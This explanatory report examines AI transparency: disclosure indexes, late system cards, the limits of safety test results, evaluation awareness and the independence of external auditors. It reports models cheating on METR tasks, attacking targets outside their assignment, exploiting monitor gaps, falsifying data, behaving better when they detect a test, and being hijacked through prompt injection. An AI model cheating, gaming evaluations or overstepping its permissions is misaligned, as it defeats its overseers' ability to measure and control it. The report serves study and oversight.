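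Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into dealing with the researchers.

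Companies scored an average of just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to recreate it. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

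The fall from 58 to 40 compares scores on largely different questions. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some questions became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for vaguely describing its model's abilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged less than 22. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of only about 6 points, on harder questions.

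Meta and Mistral have less of an excuse for their lower scores, because Google, Amazon and Anthropic faced the same new questions and lost no more than 6 points each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that Mistral stopped preparing its own report, but so did Anthropic.

Companies most often left out information about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects on the economy. Ten of the 13 companies gave no figures for energy, carbon emissions or water. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Readers need this information to tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated a memorized answer.

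Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. A system card can run to 200 pages and still leave out whole subjects, because nearly all of it describes what the finished model does.

A different choice of questions can produce a very different ranking. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used AI models to grade companies' public documents, with 45 percent of the marks for safety tests and severe risks. xAI scored about 80 percent. Part of the difference from the Stanford-led team's score may be real improvement, since that team assessed Grok 3 and the later study used documents for Grok 4.1. But a company that publishes its safety tests and hides its training data will score well in the *Atlas* and badly in the Stanford-led study. Readers who care mostly about dangerous behaviour have some reason to prefer the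 *Atlas*.

### Three other scorecards

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip through a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Only four had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of the agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing.

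Most of these agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that has a card, but Staufer's team deliberately didn't count those cards. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can create dangers that the model doesn't have on its own. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, carries out a task without stopping for approval, and security researchers found in 2025 that attackers could give it commands through text on a malicious web page. Staufer's team found no published safety evaluation of Comet. They did not test any agents themselves, so an empty entry means only that they found nothing public. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments.

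The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers conduct as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their whistleblowing policies, responses to incidents and models' scores in public safety tests. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for its work to prevent existential catastrophe. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall.

The experts relied on public documents and on a survey that only five of the companies answered. A careful company that publishes little would therefore probably get a lower grade than an equally careful one that publishes a lot. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements.

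Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several AI developers, reviewed more than 150 documents for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) to see what 13 organisations disclose after releasing their models. It checked whether they shared data on how people use the models, supported research on the social effects, reported incidents and passed on users' feedback. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often it causes harm. Its staff also worry that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly let companies share information privately.

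In all four projects, a company could do well by publishing honest evidence that its model is dangerous. It could also gain credit for a false statement if nobody caught it.

### Missing and late cards

Because the indexes record disclosure at one point each year, they count a card published six weeks after its model the same as one published on time. Anyone deciding whether to use the model during those six weeks has no card to read. Three major releases in 2025 came without a card, while two of the most closely watched releases of 2026 had one from the start.

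| Model | Release | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 (restricted) | 7 April 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Google said the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public was already using it, and calling a model experimental doesn't protect its users. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments.

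OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. This was reasonable at the time, since the company released a stronger model, o3, with a card two days later. But the developer decides which of its models count as frontier models.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after Grok 4 launched that the company had tested it for dangerous abilities. For six weeks, the public had to take his word for it because they could not see the results. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025 but no technical report, the longer document in which developers usually explain how they built and tested a model.

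The largest count of missing safety results covers Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

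The 3.6 percent figure makes the gap look larger than it is. As Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, SemiAnalysis didn't count a main model's results toward its other sizes and versions. If a company released one model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest, its figure would be 10 percent. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also release many small variants.

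SemiAnalysis warned that the lack of a published result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek says it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks. A more telling finding, which small model variants can't explain, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

The cards that companies publish vary in length more than the usual description of a few dozen to a few hundred pages suggests. The card for Mythos Preview has 244 pages, but Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six. Google puts some of its results in separate technical reports, so that number understates what it eventually published. A card can also be longer because of padding rather than because it discloses more.

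### Should readers assume the worst?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that people should infer bad news when a company stays silent. Suppose five developers have risk scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means more danger. The public knows the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can publish its true score or stay silent, and each wants to look as safe as possible.

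Suppose five developers have risk scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the public knows the scores but not which developer has which. If they all stay silent, the public will guess the average, 50, for each of them. The developers at 10 and 30 are safer than that, so they publish. The remaining three average 70, which makes the developer at 50 look riskier than it is, so it publishes too. The last two average 80, so the developer at 70 publishes. Only the riskiest developer is still silent, and the public can work out that its score is 90.

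The argument depends on several assumptions that don't fit AI companies and their customers well. If they did, nobody would need to force the companies to disclose anything.

One assumption is that publishing doesn't hurt the developer. Suppose instead that it hurts as much as appearing 25 points riskier would, because it takes staff time, helps rivals or invites lawsuits. The developer at 10 still publishes, because it would otherwise look like a 50. The silent developers then average 60, so the one at 30 publishes as well. That raises the average of the silent developers to 70, but the developer at 50 would gain only 20 points by publishing, so it stays silent. Anyone who assumed that every silent developer was a 90 would overestimate this developer's risk by 40 points.

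The public also has to notice when a developer publishes nothing. Suppose half of the public doesn't, and keeps assuming 50 for any developer that hasn't published. Once the developers at 10, 30 and 50 have published, the one at 70 will be judged a 70 if it publishes. If it doesn't, half of the public will guess 50 and the other half 80, for an average of 65. It therefore does better by not publishing, and so does the developer at 90.

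People do make this mistake. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in which one player saw a secret number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. The first players tended to hide low numbers, and the second players guessed too high when they saw nothing. These players knew the rules of a simple game, whereas someone who opens a chatbot may not know that system cards exist.

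The argument also requires that developers can't lie. If the developer at 90 can claim a 10, a published 10 is weak evidence. Lying outright about tests is risky for a company, but it can choose an easy test or a favourable setting without lying, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

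Finally, developers have to know their own scores, but they often don't for risks such as loss of human control. When a developer publishes no score, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is withholding a bad result or has no result. If companies had to publish everything they found, some might also choose not to test for these risks.

A company's silence is most suspicious when it clearly has a result and could easily publish it. OpenAI, for example, said that Astra received about half as many misbehaviour flags as its predecessor. It must have known the actual rates, and it could have published them in one line. Readers may reasonably suspect that the rates looked bad, though OpenAI may only have worried that people would misunderstand them. A company that has stopped publishing something also can't claim that publishing it is impossible. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing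 power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A delay in publishing test results doesn't always mean the results are bad. Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but they showed the model below all of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Reasons for secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. It cited competition and safety, and most developers still give some version of these reasons.

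The safety argument for withholding details is that they can help people do harm. This argument is strong for instructions, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard, and for some models. Critics usually reply that others will soon work out the same thing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, as saying of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 that "the work is very easily replicable". That was true of GPT-2, but few organisations can afford to train a model like Mythos Preview, and a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to fix their software.

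However, the danger of releasing a model doesn't justify silence about it, as Anthropic's long system card for Mythos Preview shows. A failure rate, a test date or the name of the tested version gives an attacker almost no help. Criminals may learn from a high score which model is worth stealing or misusing, but developers regularly advertise high scores to sell their models.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold training details. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that detailed documentation can expose a company's data sources and methods to competitors. IBM, which scored 95, discloses nearly everything and has stayed in business, but OpenAI would lose more by doing the same. IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

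Some companies' secrecy is harder to explain by a fear of copying. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 in the Stanford-led index, even though they had released the weights of the scored models, so competitors could already use them. They may still have wanted to protect their training methods, and they may also have worried about copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had used, and a published list of training sources could help other authors sue. A company therefore has a sensible reason to withhold such a list, but doing so makes it harder for authors to enforce their rights.

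Documentation also takes work. Mamirov and colleagues note that it requires cooperation between engineers, safety staff and communications teams, who usually work separately. A start-up with 20 employees might reasonably put this off, but a company that can raise $122 billion can afford to hire people to do it.

One company that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. A third said such transparency was inappropriate for a company focused on business customers, though the three highest scorers all have that focus. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when researchers contacted them fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

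Developers could address many objections about trade secrets by publishing their training methods a year or two after release, since those methods lose much of their commercial value as competitors catch up. Delay works less well for safety results, because people need them while they are still using the model.

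## How far can the reported test results be trusted?

Even if a developer publishes all its test results honestly, readers can still misjudge how its model will behave, because a test covers a tiny fraction of what users will do with the model and the score depends heavily on how the test was run.

### Rare failures

A tester gives a model 300 independent chances to do something harmful, and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean record would be

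0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. As a shortcut, statisticians divide 3 by the number of clean trials. If people used the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean a million failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials can't show that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a second model blocked an action that Sol tried to take. OpenAI deliberately left gaps in this safeguard, and Sol exploited them in 0.3 percent of runs. A tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 41 percent chance of never seeing Sol do this.

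The simulation in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol was a much bigger test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, had each model take the last turn, and used a monitor to grade the result. The full card gives the counts, which the short safety overview left out. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73 for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the same shortcut, with no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, or some 5,500 cases a day at 100 million daily uses.

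These limits apply only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials rule out only rates above about 26 percent. On resemblance to real use, OpenAI warns that its staff's coding tasks are a better guide to risk inside the company than to what customers will see.

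Accurate tests of the same model can give very different results, and even a small change in a task's wording can matter a great deal. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced very hard hacking puzzles next to a decoy system that it was not supposed to attack. It never attacked the decoy, while Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest effort setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own simulated hacking tasks and found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 percent).

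Other industries estimate how likely rare disasters are without waiting for them to happen. Engineers list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and combine the figures. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in a thousand when needed, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail one time in a million. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this works badly for AI because it requires people to specify most of the failures in advance, and nobody can do that for a model that people use for almost anything.

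### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with human testers. On 3 September 2026, Astra received two scores on the same games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A second harness uses OpenAI-designed features that save the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting, and 96.7 percent with the second harness even with reasoning set to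 "none".

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company explained that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. In long games, Sol also lost the record of its oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent, which usefully qualifies ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all of the games.

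Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment, while OpenAI's features are closer to what its customers use. But comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. A table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, sets Astra's 99.9 percent with OpenAI's features beside Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness, and only a footnote mentions Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site repeated the comparison at launch without the caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement in a few months.

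### METR's three figures

METR tries to measure how long a task a model can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing work that would take a person ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours.

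When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
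|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown whether it can do the work. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, so a single changed result shifts the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. The upper end of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

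METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so quoting "11.3 hours" as its finding leaves out the most important part. METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers. AISI has had the same problem, and reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

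### When a test fails to bring out an ability

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can really do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured the ability to design a weapon, Sol's original score would have understated the danger threefold without anyone lying.

Limited money and time also constrain elicitation. Evaluators usually cap how much computing power a model can spend on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes which tasks the model can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. An attacker with a large budget can exceed that cap. Ordinary mistakes can also make reported results wrong. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on its health tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

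A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who sees a low score then has to decide whether the model can't do the task, lacked the right tools, or didn't try. Testing again with more tools and a larger budget helps tell the first two explanations apart but doesn't help much in identifying the third.

For tests of dangerous abilities, the best set-up is the one that gets the highest legitimate score, even if that makes companies' results harder to compare. A company that reports a low score should say how hard it tried to get a higher one.

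### Models that notice the test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model can also behave better during tests than in ordinary use, even if its developer didn't intend it.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to hide things from its users or mislead them. Such behaviour fell from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. But Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. Some of the improvement was therefore probably a response to the test. Hobbhahn put the rate of test awareness at 1 to 2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and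 20.6 percent for an experimental model.

By September 2026 the rates were higher. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being in an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's rate was about 200 times lower, but Apollo, which had three days for its tests, said that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

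OpenAI tried to get around the problem in its replay of staff coding tasks. It showed another model pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time. Since 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart, the simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI also set aside every task in which Astra or Sol wrote that it might be in a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

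This is the best evidence in the card that Astra's improvement is real, though it removes only the suspicions that a model wrote down. That limitation matters because Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking tasks might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it correctly took to be fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card, but noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking actions they shouldn't have. A model's belief that its surroundings are simulated therefore offers little protection against real harm.

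METR anticipated part of this difficulty in June. It took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that could catch Sol cheating would probably catch something worse. But it said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra is arguably such a model. Still, critics can't count every result against OpenAI. If they treated good behaviour as just as strong a warning sign as bad behaviour, the test would provide no information. METR's point justifies giving a clean record less credit than it would otherwise deserve, and looking for evidence that is harder for a model to fake.

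### Training to the test

A model's test score can mislead even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because, as Cotra warned, training may have taught it to do well on tests of that kind.

One remedy is to write new tests once training is over. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of Astra. In one, a second model blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. In the other, Astra ran into obstacles such as a message denying it access to a file, and it looked for another way through in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. Astra's better behaviour partly carried over to situations that OpenAI hadn't trained it on. OpenAI highlighted the zero result on its launch page, while the 19 percent figure appears in the card. Most of Astra's attempts to get past the obstacles involved low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards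 that customers get.

OpenAI wrote its decoy test after the Hugging Face attack and says it didn't build training exercises to match the test. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, as a developer should. Outsiders would need to see both the training tasks and the test to judge how similar they were.

### Why testing the final version is not enough

Developers run many of their tests on a finished or nearly finished model, shortly before release, but a model can do harm earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and tests run just before release would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before its staff use them widely as coding agents.

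Late testing also misses how a model's behavior changed during training. Suppose an early version of a model cheats on a tenth of its tasks, and the developer trains it until the monitor finds no more cheating. The finished model may have stopped cheating, or it may cheat only where it isn't monitored. It passes the final test either way. Someone who had followed the training could check whether the cheating stopped everywhere at once or only in the tasks the developer was watching. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

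Apollo Research wants outside experts to assess training runs. It concedes that developers will always know their own training far better than outsiders could. But it argues that detecting a model that schemes against its developers takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group could develop those skills by working with several companies.

Testing has to continue after release. AISI recommended in 2024 that evaluators retest a model whenever its developer makes a significant change, such as connecting it to web search or letting it handle longer documents. These changes affect what the model can do, even if its weights stay the same.

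### Should the evidence be public?

Much of what readers can learn about Astra and Sol comes from details that OpenAI and METR didn't have to publish. Cotra wants much more of this evidence published, so that other scientists can rely on their own judgement and only have to trust evaluators not to lie.

Cotra argues that AI companies have trouble learning safety methods from each other. Competitors rarely exchange detailed information in private, for legal and social reasons, so their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports, which seldom explain a method well enough for anyone to copy it. Cotra also wants to involve scientists outside AI companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from moving fast. She expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, since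 a company can more easily hire a friendly one when only a verdict is required.

The opposing view is that the public doesn't need to see the evidence as long as competent people examine it. Apollo suggests that an independent party could review sensitive details of a company's training and report only the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessors can be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. Few readers could judge the raw results of a test on biological weapons, and some of those who could are people who might build such weapons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators also have secrets to protect. Once test questions become public, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and the test loses its value.

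METR's work on Sol is a good case for comparing the two views. METR published all three figures, so an outsider who thinks cheating shows ability can give a reason for disagreeing with METR. If it had published only a sentence saying that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, it would have accurately summarized expert opinion, but readers would not have known that the main measurement had failed.

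Summaries are good enough when experts agree on what would settle a question, such as whether a company ran a certain test on a certain date. But specialists disagree about what the evidence means when the question is whether a model is likely to deceive its makers, and a summary hides that disagreement. Cotra has the better argument on questions like this. The objections about secrecy are also weak, since evaluators can keep their test questions private and still publish the number of runs, the settings and the rules for counting a failure.

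Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will leave gaps. In its own report on the Hugging Face attack, METR described its methods but didn't share its code or prompts. Her proposal would also make evaluators' mistakes easier to find. Since she is an evaluator herself, the proposal goes against her own interest, which is a reason to take it seriously.

### Results that deserve more confidence

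Results that demonstrate an ability are the easiest to trust. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, and OpenAI published the proof. Mathematicians can check it without trusting the company or knowing which harness it used. A model that notices it is being tested may behave better, but that won't enable it to prove a theorem beyond its ability. A demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much people helped. It also has to be genuine, unlike Sol's stolen answers. With those caveats, evidence that a model can do something dangerous deserves more confidence than evidence that it can't.

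Independent replication helps most when the second group changes the method. Running the same test again mainly catches mistakes, such as the wrong settings OpenAI used in its health tests. AISI learned more about Astra by building a different hacking scenario, in which the model did things it hadn't done in OpenAI's. ARC Prize did its own testing of Astra, on games it doesn't fully publish, so the public doesn't have to rely on OpenAI for either score.

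Comparisons between models tested under identical conditions are usually more reliable than absolute rates. If a monitor misses a similar share of each model's misbehaviour, the ratio between the numbers of cases it flags will still be about right. That assumption is risky for Astra and Sol, because Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor may miss a larger share of its misbehaviour.

Results reported with their uncertainty also deserve more trust than single figures. METR's range of 5 to 40 hours shows how far its estimate could move. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A reported zero should come with at least the number of runs, because none in 54,218 is much stronger evidence that an event is rare than none in 300.

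## Who outside the company checks, and what may they publish?

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. The public therefore depends on a few organisations whose agreements with developers determine what they can examine and what they can make public.

### Governments, non-profits and firms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about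 half the time. An attacker could have used it to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI told the public about this two months after the joint work. Developers also published AISI's results on Opus 5 and Astra in their system cards. A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it relies on the developer's cooperation when no law requires it.

METR, a non-profit, tested Opus 5.5 without payment. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal, and says the companies gave it computing credits and non-public access. The post also quotes ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, warning that no one could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities until ARC had tested the final version and done some extra training of its own.

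OpenAI has since reported giving outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Outside groups also tested GPT-5 in areas ranging from deception to planning laboratory experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI told the Institute that it reports such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI chooses which findings the cards include. Readers can find Apollo's contributions to these cards, including its July 2026 tests of Sol for deception and sabotage, through Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

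Commercial firms usually charge for their work. A firm that wants more contracts has a reason to be thorough, because its reputation depends on good work, but also a reason not to upset the customer. Non-profits that refuse payment avoid only part of this problem because they can still lose access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

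### How deep the checks go

Brundage and colleagues sort outside checks into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly report on a single system. The paper puts the best practice of January 2026 at level 1. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

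METR's ten-day test of Opus 5.5 belongs at level 1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further in some ways, because it covered companies rather than single models. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. But METR relied on the companies for much of this information, and they approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The access that Anthropic gave METR in October comes closest to level 2.

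A higher level means the auditor could see more, not that the company is safer. A level 2 audit could find serious problems that a level 1 test would have missed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change.

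The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. These organisations would get more access and influence if companies adopted the scale. That is a reason to carefully check their argument for more auditing, but other industries' experience with auditors supports most of it.

### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's commitment to "employee-like access".

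Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

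The evaluators are right about this. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting and other services for Enron than from the audit. The US Congress then banned auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. Faculty's staff may be excellent and honest, but a damaging report could cost their parent company far more than the evaluation contract is worth. The best argument against choosing a business partner as an evaluator comes from Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, who told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

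#### The argument over publication

In October, Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, both companies had been seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two main sources, both anonymous, said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

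Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that it described some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators, which could include Faculty. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

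OpenAI's answer didn't match its most recent pilot. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August and gave the company a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

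The people who spoke to Reuters may have wanted to pressure the companies during the negotiations. If so, it may have worked, because the terms Anthropic announced a week after the talks moved on were much more generous.

#### The October and November agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees access broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Knowing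 the evaluator's tier therefore helps readers judge a claim that "an independent evaluator" reviewed a Claude model.

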